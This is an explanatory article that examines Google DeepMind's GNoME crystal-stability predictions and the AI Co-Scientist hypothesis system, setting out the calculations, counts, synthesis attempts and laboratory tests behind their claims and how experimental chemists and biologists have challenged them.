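# Google DeepMind's GNoME and AI Co-Scientist: the claims and how experimental scientists have responded

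## What GNoME claimed and what "stable" means in it

GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) is a machine-learning system from Google DeepMind that predicts which inorganic crystals are stable. On 29 November 2023, two of its developers, Merchant and Cubuk (2023), announced 2.2 million new crystals in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* and identified 380,000 as the most stable. Chemists who make crystals objected. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. A similar argument has since developed in biology over Google's AI co-scientist, a 2025 system that proposes research hypotheses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects such systems to speed up science greatly. Much of the dispute over GNoME is about what a few words mean.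 This section starts with "stable" because the other claims for the system depend on it.

### Crystals, energies and the convex hull

An inorganic crystal is a solid whose atoms repeat in a regular three-dimensional pattern. Table salt and the lithium cobalt oxide in phone batteries are examples. Chemists describe a crystal by its composition (which elements, in what ratio) and its structure (where the atoms are). One composition can have several structures, as carbon does in graphite and diamond.

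Whether a proposed crystal could exist depends first on its energy, which researchers usually calculate with density functional theory (DFT). The exact equations for many interacting electrons are too hard to solve, so DFT works with the density of electrons in space and uses a formula called a functional to approximate the part of the energy that is hard to calculate. GNoME's developers used a common functional, PBE. A DFT program takes a trial arrangement of atoms, computes its energy and the force on each atom, and moves the atoms until the energy stops falling. The result normally applies at absolute zero.

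A compound is stable if no other arrangement of the same atoms, including a mixture of two or three different compounds, has lower energy. For two elements, this can be shown on a graph of energy per atom against composition, with a string pulled tight underneath all the points. The string is the convex hull. Compounds on it are stable, while a compound above it would release energy by decomposing into a mixture, and its height above the string is the energy released per atom. With more elements the string becomes a surface, but the reasoning is the same.

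In an invented example of how the hull moves, the pure elements A and B have energy 0, and the only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom. The old hull runs in straight lines from A to AB and from AB to B.

Now someone calculates A₃B and gets −0.53. At that composition the old hull stands at −0.50, so A₃B is below it and becomes part of a new hull. Someone else calculates A₂B and gets −0.675. The old hull there stands at −0.667, so A₂B is below the old hull too. But A₃B has pulled the string down. One unit of A₃B and one of AB contain the same six atoms as two units of A₂B, and their average energy is

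(4 × −0.53 + 2 × −1.00) / 6 = −0.687 eV per atom.

A₂B is therefore 12 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom above the updated hull and should decompose into A₃B and AB. Both A₂B and A₃B count towards GNoME's 2.2 million, but only A₃B counts towards the 380,000.

If A₂B had already been listed in a database as stable, it would have lost that status when A₃B was added. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the *Nature* paper behind the announcement, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) report that GNoME displaced at least 5,000 "stable" materials from earlier databases in this way. They accept that later discoveries could also displace GNoME's own entries.

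In GNoME, "stable" means "on the calculated hull, given everything calculated so far". Compounds off the hull can still exist. Diamond, for example, has higher energy than graphite but lasts indefinitely because its atoms have no easy path to graphite's structure. Being on the hull also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make a compound. Schlesinger and Bartel (2026) call thermodynamic stability an effective preliminary filter, but say the core bottleneck is predicting whether and how a compound can be made.

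### From known crystals to new candidates

GNoME starts from crystals in two open collections of DFT results, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). A program swaps elements in these crystals for others, guided by how often each swap occurs among known compounds. The developers adjusted these probabilities so that the program would also try unusual swaps. They also allowed partial swaps, in which the new element replaces the old one in only some of its positions, producing structures that full swaps cannot. Merchant and colleagues trace 232,477 of their 381,000 final structures to a partial swap at some step in their derivation. The substitution method produced more than a billion candidates.

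The other route starts from a chemical formula alone. If a network predicts that the formula is likely to have a stable structure, the program generates 100 random but physically sensible structures for it and evaluates them with DFT.

DFT is too slow for a billion candidates, so GNoME uses neural networks to estimate their energies. Its graph neural networks treat each atom as a node and link atoms within 4 ångströms of each other. Information passes along those links for a few rounds, and the network then outputs an estimate of the crystal's energy. The candidates' atoms are not yet in their lowest-energy arrangement, so the program tries each candidate at 20 sizes and keeps the lowest estimate. Ten networks make the prediction, and the spread of their estimates roughly indicates how reliable it is. For training, the developers let through any candidate within 50 meV per atom of the hull,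 to avoid discarding good ones over a small error.

DFT then computes the energies of the remaining candidates. The results are added to the training data, and the new stable crystals are added to the structures to be modified in the next round. The developers ran six rounds.

The first network, trained on about 69,000 materials, had an average error of 21 meV per atom, against 28 for earlier work, and the final networks reached 11. The hit rate, which is the share of the networks' "stable" picks that DFT confirms, rose from below 6% to above 80% for candidates with a structure. For the formula-only route it rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with about 1% in earlier searches. Merchant and colleagues kept every composition in the test set out of the training set, so the networks could not score well by memorizing near-duplicates. They also report useful predictions for crystals with five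 or more elements, although the training data had included no more than four.

Results are similar in an outside benchmark, Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*. About 84% of the crystals that GNoME labels stable are stable according to DFT, compared with 51% of those labeled stable by an earlier model, CHGNet. The announcement's "50%, to 80%" comes from this comparison.

This is impressive as computing, and critics have mostly not disputed it. But the 80% hit rate compares GNoME's predictions with DFT calculations. It means that a chemist who ran DFT on GNoME's picks would waste little computer time, but it doesn't measure how often the chemist could make those materials in a furnace.

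### How much the verdict depends on the calculation

In the invented example, A₂B was 8 meV below the old hull and 12 meV above the new one. GNoME's average error of 11 meV is about as large as these margins. Riebesell (2025) points out that even an accurate energy model can produce many false positives when its predictions fall close to the hull. GNoME's final list avoids this problem because every entry's energy was calculated with DFT, but DFT has errors of its own.

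Merchant and colleagues tested for that by recalculating part of the list with r²SCAN, a newer and generally more accurate functional. 84% of the two- and three-element crystals stayed stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project. 86.8% of the four-element crystals they tested also stayed stable.

Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, analysed the 139,541 recalculated entries that DeepMind released and found that the share unstable under r²SCAN depends on both the comparison set and the chemistry. Overall, 13.0% are unstable when compared with Materials Project compounds, and 25.8% when compared with the widest set of competing compounds in the release. Among four-element compounds, the rate is 4.0% for alloys-by-formula that contain neither a rare earth nor one of the common magnetic metals and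 their neighbours in the periodic table, and 30.7% for oxides that contain such a metal but no rare earth. For compounds containing iron, the rate is 42.8%.

Aduru calls this a disagreement between two methods and does not say which is right. In earlier work that Aduru cites, Bartel and colleagues checked 646 decomposition reactions against experiment and found average errors of 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 for SCAN, the parent of r²SCAN. Those errors are about six times the margin that decided whether A₂B counted as stable. Merchant and colleagues respond that the four-element discoveries lie about as far from competing phases as the older Materials Project entries do, so the new crystals are not simply filling in the hull by tiny margins. That is a fair defence of the list as a whole, but it gives little assurance about any one entry near the stability cutoff.

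### Reconciling the counts

Several totals are in circulation, and most of them are right about something.

| Figure | What it counts | Made or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Crystals in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of published structures, that are stable by calculation | Made |
| 48,000 | All calculated-stable crystals known by mid-2023 apart from GNoME's, including the 20,000 | Partly made, the rest predicted |
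| 2.2 million | GNoME structures below the earlier hull | Predicted |
| 381,000 | GNoME structures on the updated hull (380,000 in the announcement) | Predicted |
| 384,870 | Entries that Cheetham and Seshadri counted in the public list of stable structures | Predicted |
| 421,000 | Everything on the updated hull, old and new | Mostly predicted |
| 554,054 | Entries that Aduru counted in the current, wider release | Predicted |

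The figures of 48,000 and 381,000 add up to 429,000, which is 8,000 more than the reported total. The extra 8,000 are presumably older compounds that GNoME's discoveries pushed off the hull, which fits with the "at least 5,000" in the paper. The list grew to 554,054 because Google DeepMind began in August 2024 to include everything within 1 meV per atom of the hull, according to its *Materials Discovery* (2023), the page from which researchers download the data.

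The 2.2 million is the loosest of these numbers. Merchant and colleagues sometimes describe the earlier hull as the Materials Project's and sometimes as that of several datasets combined. In a set of conference slides, *Scaling up materials discovery via deep learning*, their co-author Aykol (2024) uses the phrase "stable with respect to Materials Project". A compound can more easily fall below a hull built from fewer compounds. By DeepMind's own later calculation, more than four in five of the 2.2 million are like A₂B, below the earlier hull but above the new one.

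The smaller number also depends on the calculations used. Alexandria, another large database of calculated crystals, has its own hull, and *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database*, a December 2025 paper, puts 175,000 compounds on it out of 5.8 million structures. The Materials Project may show yet another figure for GNoME. In *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, a question on a materials-science forum, Ballmer reported finding 45,608 entries there. The reply was that the Project planned to first release about 119,000 materials that were also stable under r²SCAN.

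The more eye-catching totals in the announcement come from filtering the same predictions. They include 52,000 layered compounds, compared with about 1,000 identified previously, and 528 possible lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as in an earlier study. Merchant and Cubuk also say that GNoME multiplied the number of "technologically viable" materials known to humanity, but a hull calculation doesn't show that a material is technologically viable. About 5% of the 421,000 had a matching experimental record when the paper came out.

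### The 736 crystals that other laboratories made

DeepMind's experimental evidence is that others had already made some of the crystals on its list. In January 2023 the team searched the ICSD and found 4,235 matches by composition. Software could read the structures of 4,180 of these, and 736 of those experimental structures matched GNoME's. One of the 736 is Mo₅GeB₂, in which Ruan and colleagues had reported superconductivity in 2021.

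These chemists had made their compounds for their own reasons, and DeepMind found the overlap with GNoME's predictions afterwards. None of them was following the predictions, which came out ten months after the search. In a Berkeley Lab (2023) press release, Cubuk says that external researchers "verified" the materials, which makes it sound as if they had set out to test a prediction.

That independence gives the matches their value. A formula fixes the ratio of the elements but allows many arrangements of the atoms, so hundreds of agreements on the arrangement are hard to explain by chance. The remaining 3,444 are not all errors, because an ICSD entry may record a form that exists only at high temperature, or one that the matching software could not handle. Merchant and colleagues regard 736 as a likely lower bound. They also looked at 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added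 since their starting snapshot. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, and 91% of those agreed on structure. This is weaker experimental support, since the Materials Project's entries are themselves calculations, though often of crystals that someone has made.

The announcement describes all 736 as "concurrent work", but the paper's methods section counts only 184 of them as new discoveries since the project began. The other 552 were apparently already in the literature when GNoME started, and missing from its initial data. They still test whether the method finds the right structure, but they are weaker evidence that it can predict materials before laboratories make them.

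Merchant and Cubuk conclude that the matches show GNoME's predictions "accurately reflect reality". This is true of the matched crystals, but the matches don't establish it for the other 380,000. The 736 are about 0.2% of the list and far from a random sample. Chemists choose targets they think they can make, from elements they can buy, often close to compounds they already know. Crystals in the ICSD have been through that selection, while failed syntheses usually leave no record. The 0.2% is therefore neither a success rate nor a failure rate. To learn what fraction of GNoME's list is real, someone would have to draw entries at random, try to make them and publish the failures as well.

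DeepMind has not raised the figure in its later statements. Aykol still gave 736 in slides from October 2024. In 2024 the company told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and that scientists had independently synthesised "hundreds" of the predicted materials. In 2025 a spokesperson told Nature that the number was more than 700. Aykol also gives a different kind of evidence, on a much smaller scale, from a case where the prediction came before the synthesis. Miura and colleagues used GNoME's predicted stabilities to help make new four-element chlorides.

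## Whether the predicted crystals are new, can be made and are useful

The chlorides are a rare case of chemists testing GNoME's predictions in the laboratory. Most of the early scrutiny involved no experiments. In April 2024 Cheetham and Seshadri, who have spent decades discovering inorganic compounds, checked GNoME entries for novelty, credibility and evidence of usefulness. Novel meant more than a trivial extension of a known compound, and credible meant that someone could make that composition with that structure.

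They used two samples. One was the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, where the Materials Project displayed part of the list with structural details. They searched these for obvious faults, so this sample shows what kinds of fault exist but not how common they are. They also picked 10 entries at random from all 384,870. This second sample is small, but because it is random, it can support an estimate of how common faults are.

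### Novelty

Cheetham and Seshadri found the same type of structure in the ICSD for all ten random entries. If only 74% of the full list had known structures, ten matches in a row would happen about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The sample therefore gives 95% confidence that at least about 74% of the list has known structures, but up to 100,000 entries could still have structures nobody has seen.

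A structure type is a pattern of positions that different elements can fill, so an important new material can have a known structure type. Silicon, for example, has the same structure type as diamond. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, call a compound compositionally new if nobody has reported its formula, and structurally novel only if its arrangement has no adequate precedent. Merchant and colleagues, who developed GNoME, aimed for compositional novelty and allowed element swaps only when the resulting composition was missing from the Materials Project and the OQMD. Google answered the criticism by saying that putting different elements into known structures was by design, according to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*.

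The value of a new composition depends on how much it differs from known ones. One GNoME entry is K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂, an arsenate. Arsenates often have the same structures as phosphates, and chemists described the matching phosphate, K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, in 1976. The predicted crystal's repeating unit is 3–4% longer on each edge than the phosphate's and otherwise almost identical. A solid-state chemist could have made that prediction without a computer. Cheetham told 404 Media that most of the entries he had examined might be credible, but were "simple derivatives of things that are already known".

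Merchant and colleagues' count of new structure prototypes seems to contradict this. Using software that groups crystals by how their atoms are arranged, they found more than 45,500, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. The two findings are partly compatible. If each new prototype had only one crystal, these crystals would make up 12% of the list, and a random sample of ten would include none of them more than a quarter of the time.

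But the counts also depend on different criteria for whether two arrangements are the same. One of the ten random entries is Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, in which each of the five elements has its own positions. Hafnium and zirconium are almost chemically identical, and in a metal-rich compound niobium would probably mix with them too. If these three count as one element, the ratio of their atoms to iridium and nitrogen is 16:8:4, the same as in Zr₄Ir₂N, a compound in the ICSD. The structure matches as well. The entry is new only if hafnium, zirconium and niobium occupy separate positions.

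### Credibility and disorder

Cheetham and Seshadri's main objection is that in most cases where GNoME gives different metals separate positions, the metals would not stay separate in a real crystal. Their clearest example is TbSmSeO₂, in which GNoME puts terbium and samarium in separate positions. The two form ions with the same charge and nearly the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms), so each fits easily in the other's position. In a real crystal they would almost certainly be scattered at random over the same positions, which chemists call disorder. The result would have the structure of La₂SeO₂, known since 1960.

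DFT misses this because the calculation leaves out heat. At a given temperature, a solid settles into the state with the lowest free energy, which is its energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy measures how many arrangements are possible, and a random mixture has far more of them than an ordered crystal. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, give the standard formula for ideal mixing:

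ΔS = −k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ per position,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and xᵢ is the fraction of positions that element i occupies. For a half-and-half mixture this comes to k ln 2. At 1,000 °C, a typical temperature for making such compounds, it lowers the free energy by 76 meV for each shared position. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are in such positions, so the gain is about 30 meV per atom. Keeping terbium and samarium apart would have to save more energy than that, which is unlikely for two such similar ions. At absolute zero the entropy term vanishes, and the ordered version wins even if its advantage is a tiny fraction of 1 meV. The calculations also use small repeating units, in which each atom has to go somewhere definite, so a random mixture is never among the candidates.

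Artificial ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry. La₂SeO₂ looks the same when every atom is reflected through a central point, but TbSmSeO₂ does not, because the reflection would put terbium where samarium should be. Only crystals without such a centre of symmetry can be piezoelectric, so a search for piezoelectrics could pick out the ordered version by mistake.

Cheetham and Seshadri found the same effect across the whole list. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups according to their symmetry. The four most common groups in GNoME's list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together they hold about 35% of the entries (the paper gives 34%, but its counts add up to 35%). In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common groups lacks a centre, and it holds 1% of the entries. The two most common groups in the ICSD hold about 8% each, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% in GNoME's list. Some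 real crystals lose symmetry when they cool, but Cheetham and Seshadri saw no sign of that in the entries they examined.

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, tried to estimate how much of GNoME's list is disordered, meaning that different elements share positions in the crystal. They trained a neural network on measured crystals from the ICSD to predict disorder from a chemical formula alone. It was right for 90% of the crystals held back from training, while calling them all ordered would have been right for 65%. They ran it on the 554,054 entries of GNoME's wider release, and it classed 84% as probably disordered, or 80% with a stricter threshold that had kept false alarms below 5% on the ICSD. The figures for the Materials Project, excluding crystals that are also in the ICSD, were 47% and 39%.

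Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to the exact percentages because GNoME's compositions are unlike those in the training data. They also tested the network on two sets of crystals that other chemists had already judged to be disordered. It flagged nine of Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries and 16 of 23 compounds from another project with known disordered forms. Because both sets contained only crystals judged to be disordered, the tests could reveal missed cases but not false alarms. Peng and Zhong add that order is a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no label hides. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong for disorder to be a minor problem. The figure is high partly because GNoME's list has many compounds of four or more elements, and the more elements a crystal has, the more likely it is that two of them are similar enough to mix.

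If a predicted crystal turns out to be disordered, its formula is often still right, but its structure is different and its properties may be too. The University of Bayreuth announced that most of the materials in the database could behave quite differently from the predictions. In the paper itself, Jakob and colleagues are milder, saying that the ordered version can still be used to estimate properties to some extent.

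Other entries have simpler problems. TbSmF₃₀ has far more fluorine than its two metals can bind, and much of the excess is F₂ molecules in the predicted structure. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that such entries come from the difficulty of calculating the energies of gases and solids on the same scale. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that most high-school students could see something wrong with another prediction, H₂O₁₁.

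In their conclusion, Merchant and colleagues at DeepMind list the entropy of different atomic arrangements among the open problems, along with whether the crystals can be made. They do not estimate how many entries either problem affects.

### Utility

Some entries are impractical because of the elements they contain. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 with promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts. A tonne of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up 11% of the list. They are a sign that nobody had edited the list with users in mind, but users can remove them in seconds, so they are not a serious flaw in the other 89%.

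The lithium conductors are a better test, because the team used them as an example of how the list could be useful. A solid battery electrolyte has to let lithium ions through and survive contact with both electrodes. Large, soft ions such as telluride and iodide hold lithium loosely, so it moves easily, but they react too readily at the voltages in a battery. Oxide and fluoride are more durable but hold lithium more tightly. Cheetham and Seshadri call the proposed conductors encouraging, but object that they contain soft ions. The screening that produced the 528 candidates included calculated stability against lithium metal, which covers one of the two electrodes. Nobody had shown that any of the 528 works in a battery.

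They therefore object to the word "material", which they say their field usually reserves for compounds that do something useful. Since nobody had demonstrated a use for any of the 384,870 compositions, they argue that GNoME produced a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, as the Materials Project also lists thousands of crystals with no known use. But it also bears on the announcement, which described the entries as materials that could power future technologies.

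Cheetham said that he would not comb through more than two million compositions to find a material for a particular job. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton, pointed out that researchers know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record. Cheetham and Seshadri accept, however, that a longer list gives researchers more candidates when they search for a particular property. They had found in earlier work that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring known compounds, and they write that a tenfold larger stock should make breakthroughs more likely.

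They were also more positive about the method than the headlines suggested. They found the overall compositions credible, which gave them confidence that "the underlying approach is sound". They were impressed that GNoME had found new compositions in the sigma phases, a complicated family of alloys. They had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", but expected the list to contain some. They advised building in basic chemistry, such as the near-equivalence of the rare earths, and comparing the predictions with the literature before publishing them.

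DeepMind has not published a point-by-point answer. It has stood by the paper and mostly emphasised the list's value to other researchers. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Cubuk had hoped that GNoME would "drive forward research into inorganic crystals". Six months after the critique, Aykol ended his slides by claiming that GNoME "enabled synthesis of new compounds". The chlorides support that claim for a few compounds.

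### Attempts to make predicted crystals

The best-known attempt to make predicted crystals was by the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that published its results alongside GNoME's. Its targets came from the Materials Project, and the team only cross-checked them against DeepMind's data, so the work did not test GNoME's list. The robots worked through 58 targets in 17 days, and Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported 41 new compounds. Leeman and colleagues (2024), a group that included Schoop and Palgrave, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that "no new materials have been discovered in that work". *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in their analysis, about two thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the ordered targets, and that chemists had already reported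 most of the rest. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) found close matches in the ICSD for every product. In a 2026 correction, Szymanski and colleagues reduced the count to 36 of 57. They conceded much of the critics' case on novelty, explaining that "new" had meant new to their prediction platform and that they had counted partly disordered versions as successes.

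A later project did include GNoME's predictions. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, trained a model to recognise which compounds in the Materials Project people had made. They used it to rank 4.4 million structures from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria. After dropping toxic compounds, non-oxides and anything that appeared to be known already, they chose 24 targets. Software proposed the ingredients and temperature for each. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 contained the target.

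Six of those 16 targets came from GNoME, and they did worse than the rest. Nd₃BTeO₉ formed almost pure, but other chemists had already reported making it in 2023. A compound with the composition of Sr₄Al₆MoO₁₆ also formed, though the sample was too impure to rule out one of three known forms. The other four failed. Each target had only one eight-hour firing, so a different recipe might have worked. By Di Gianluca and colleagues' count, six of the seven targets that formed across all 16 had been made before, so even the overall result is weak evidence of discovery. The seventh, a new form of Y₂MnFeO₆, made up 3.3% of its sample.

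Schoop's group started with a crystal structure that no program had predicted. Zhang and colleagues grew GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄, which share a previously unreported structure type made of two familiar kinds of slab stacked with a sideways shift. They then tested whether two generative models, which propose crystal structures directly, could find it. GNoME was not tested, and none of the targets came from it. Microsoft's MatterGen received only the formulas and produced 10,000 candidates for each compound, none of which matched. DiffCSP++ also received the correct symmetry and the set of positions that the atoms occupy. It produced no matches at the normal tolerance, and 6 and 13 near misses for the two compounds at a looser one.

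Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not prove the models could never find the structure. The test covers only one structure type, and an unusually large one. DFT puts GdNiSn₄ on the convex hull and LuNiSn₄ only 2.9 meV per atom above it, so a DFT filter would have marked both as promising. The models' difficulty was proposing the right candidate. GNoME has a related limitation, because its main route starts from structures already in the databases. Those structures can also be wrong. An incorrect structure for LuNiSn₄, published in 2000, had entered the Materials Project, where several sister compounds have the same incorrect structure.

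The most informative laboratory test so far is from November 2026, by Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project, the OQMD or Alexandria lists as on or near the hull. None came from GNoME's list, but the predictions rest on the same kind of calculation. Ten targets came from combinations of elements with no known three-element compound, and 16 from combinations with exactly one. The other eight were compounds that Jakob and colleagues' network had rated unlikely to be disordered. The team melted the elements together in an electric arc, reheated eight samples for a week at 1,000 °C, and identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

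| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| A predicted structure on the hull | 6 |
| Another ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| A different disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate compounds | 11 |
| Products that the team could not identify | 4 |

Eight of the 34 therefore formed as ordered compounds, and three of those had been made before. Another three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new. The other two were partly new. Chemists had listed the composition YCoSi₃ in 1974 without giving its structure, and YAl₃Cu₂ has a structure type already known for the same three elements in another ratio. The count of ordered compounds could be slightly low, because the X-ray data were not enough to distinguish order from disorder in three of the samples classed as disordered.

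Predicted disorder was the best warning sign of failure. The network gave 14 of the targets a more than 50% chance of being disordered, and none of them formed as predicted. It gives 84% of the crystals in GNoME's wider release a more than 50% chance of disorder too. If the pattern carried over, most of GNoME's crystals would not form with their predicted structures. However, 14 failures out of 14 are compatible with a true success rate of up to 19%. Cooling quickly from a melt also tends to freeze disorder in, so slower methods at lower temperatures might do better for some compounds.

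The team also found a combination of filters that picked out the successes. Eleven of the 34 targets had a disorder probability below 20%, were below the OQMD's hull, and had structures that calculations predicted would be stable against vibrations. Eight of the 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team derived this rule from the same results, so it still needs to be tested on new targets. It may also favour compounds that people have already made, since the network learned from such compounds. Five of the eight targets chosen for low disorder formed, but all three entirely new compounds came from the other lists.

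Careful selection has worked before. In 2015 Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds from one well-understood chemical family, and 15 formed with the predicted ordered structure. The six they obtained pure were at least 130 meV per atom lower in energy than the competing compounds, about five times the typical margin for the compounds made successfully in Florida.

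## What counts as laboratory validation of a Co-Scientist hypothesis

The Florida chemists could compare an X-ray pattern with a predicted structure and see whether the compound had formed. Tests of biological hypotheses are rarely as conclusive. Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, proposes hypotheses such as "this class of drug should reduce scarring in the liver". A laboratory can test that in a dish of cells, in an animal or in patients, and ideas that succeed in cells often fail in later tests.

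Google says that experiments have validated several of the system's hypotheses, but "validated" covers three kinds of result, and only the first adds to scientific knowledge. An experiment may confirm a prediction that nobody had tested. It may find an effect that other researchers had already published. Or the system may arrive at something that a laboratory has already found but not yet published, in which case there is no new experiment.

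Researchers from Google Research, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, with collaborators at several universities and hospitals, first described AI Co-Scientist in a preprint in February 2025. *Nature* published a revised version by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in May 2026 (volume 655, pages 487–496).

### How the system produces and ranks hypotheses

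Co-Scientist is a group of agents, each running Google's Gemini language model with its own instructions. In the launch post, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) describe it as a "virtual scientific collaborator". A scientist writes a goal in ordinary language and can add constraints or attach papers. A supervisor agent then turns the goal into tasks for the other agents.

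A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. A reflection agent reviews each draft as a referee would, looking for earlier work that already proposed the idea or contradicts it. It can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check them one by one. Other agents group near-duplicates, combine or simplify the better ideas, and collect recurring criticisms, which are added to the agents' instructions for the next round. Gemini doesn't change during a run, so everything the system learns about a problem is in the text the agents pass to each other.

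The hypotheses also compete in a tournament, scored with the Elo system from chess. A new hypothesis starts at 1200 points. When hypotheses A and B meet, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A hypothesis rated 1400 should therefore beat one rated 1200 about 76% of the time. It gains a few points if it does and loses many more if it doesn't. For highly rated hypotheses the match is a debate of several turns, and for the rest it is a single comparison.

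Gemini judges every match, so a high rating means that it judged one argument more convincing than others. This is useful for sorting hundreds of drafts but is not laboratory evidence. Google's team checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and found that higher-rated answers were more often right. The top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. That is some reassurance, although GPQA questions have settled answers, unlike research questions. The team also asked biomedical experts to compare the system's output with that of other models on 11 research goals. The experts preferred Co-Scientist's output, but the developers described the sample as small.

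### Leukaemia drugs

The first laboratory case was repurposing existing drugs to treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), a fast-growing blood cancer. Co-Scientist proposed and ranked candidates, specialists reviewed the top 30 and picked five, and a laboratory tested those five on leukaemia cells. Three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the cells' survival. Binimetinib was the most potent, halving survival in the most sensitive cell line at a very low concentration of 7 nanomolar.

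The system and the specialists together produced the three-in-five success rate. Separating their contributions would require running the same test on candidates the specialists rejected and on others they picked without the system's help.

Two of the three successful drugs had also already been tested in leukaemia patients. Binimetinib blocks MEK, an enzyme in a growth signal that is overactive in many cancers. Maiti and colleagues published a phase II trial of it in AML patients in 2019, and few of them responded. Pacritinib blocks FLT3, which is mutated in about a third of AML cases, and had been through an early trial in such patients. Both results therefore repeat known effects, and the binimetinib trial shows that a drug that works in cell lines can fail to help most patients. The third, cerivastatin, is a cholesterol drug that its maker withdrew worldwide in 2001 after patients died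 of muscle breakdown.

The preprint contains a better test, in which the team asked for candidates with no published link to AML and tried three of them. One, KIRA6, worked in several cell lines at nanomolar concentrations. This confirmed a new prediction but did not show that the reasoning behind it was right. The system proposed KIRA6 because it blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with stress. But in 2019 Mahameed and colleagues had found that KIRA6 also strongly blocks KIT, a growth-signal receptor on many leukaemia cells, so the cells may have died for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. Testing whether KIRA6 still kills the cells when IRE1α is genetically switched off would help to settle this.

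The *Nature* version adds drug combinations for AML. A combination has to meet a higher standard than a single drug, because two drugs that each kill cells will usually kill more of them together. If one drug kills 40% of the cells, another kills 30%, and they act independently, together they should kill 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Only a combination that kills clearly more than that suggests that the drugs strengthen each other's effect.

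Some doctors were unimpressed from the start. The pathologist Favia Dubyk complained to TechCrunch about "the lack of information provided", according to Futurism, and said that no legitimate scientist would take the results seriously. That is too harsh on the preprint, which names the drugs and shows how the cells responded to each dose. But her doubt is still reasonable, because a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish is only useful if it spares healthy blood-forming cells at the same dose, and most compounds that pass this first test never become treatments.

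### Liver fibrosis

Fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue. In the liver, much of it comes from myofibroblasts, cells that produce collagen after an injury. Gary Peltz, a physician and geneticist at Stanford, wanted drugs that would stop these cells from forming. He asked AI Co-Scientist about epigenetic causes, which are changes in how a cell packages and marks its DNA that influence which genes are active. He was drafting a grant application on the subject, and told PsyPost that he "was surprised by the AI co-scientist output".

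The system suggested three targets, and Peltz's group tested one drug against each in organoids, tiny clumps of human liver tissue containing several cell types. The researchers exposed the organoids to TGF-β, a signalling protein that promotes scarring, and analysed images to track fibrosis and toxicity. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Inchai and colleagues, 2025), a preprint with several Google co-authors, reported that two of the three drugs worked. One inhibits HDACs, enzymes that tighten the packaging of DNA, and the other inhibits BRD4, a protein that helps to switch genes on. The third drug, which targets the enzyme DNMT1, did not work.

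The preprint covered 14 drugs, and the journal version, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, covered 25. Five had a significant effect, the two from Co-Scientist and three already known to be antifibrotic. The known drugs serve as a check on the method, since an organoid test that missed them could not be trusted.

The best-known number from this work is 91%, which Google DeepMind (2026) describes as the share of "a damage response" that the HDAC inhibitor vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, blocked. In the journal article, the figure refers to changes in the structure of chromatin, the packaged form of DNA, after exposure to TGF-β. It is easy to misread as a 91% reduction in scarring.

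DeepMind also presents the result as a contest between the system and Peltz. Two of the system's three picks helped. Peltz had picked two drugs himself because they were prominent in the fibrosis literature, and neither helped.

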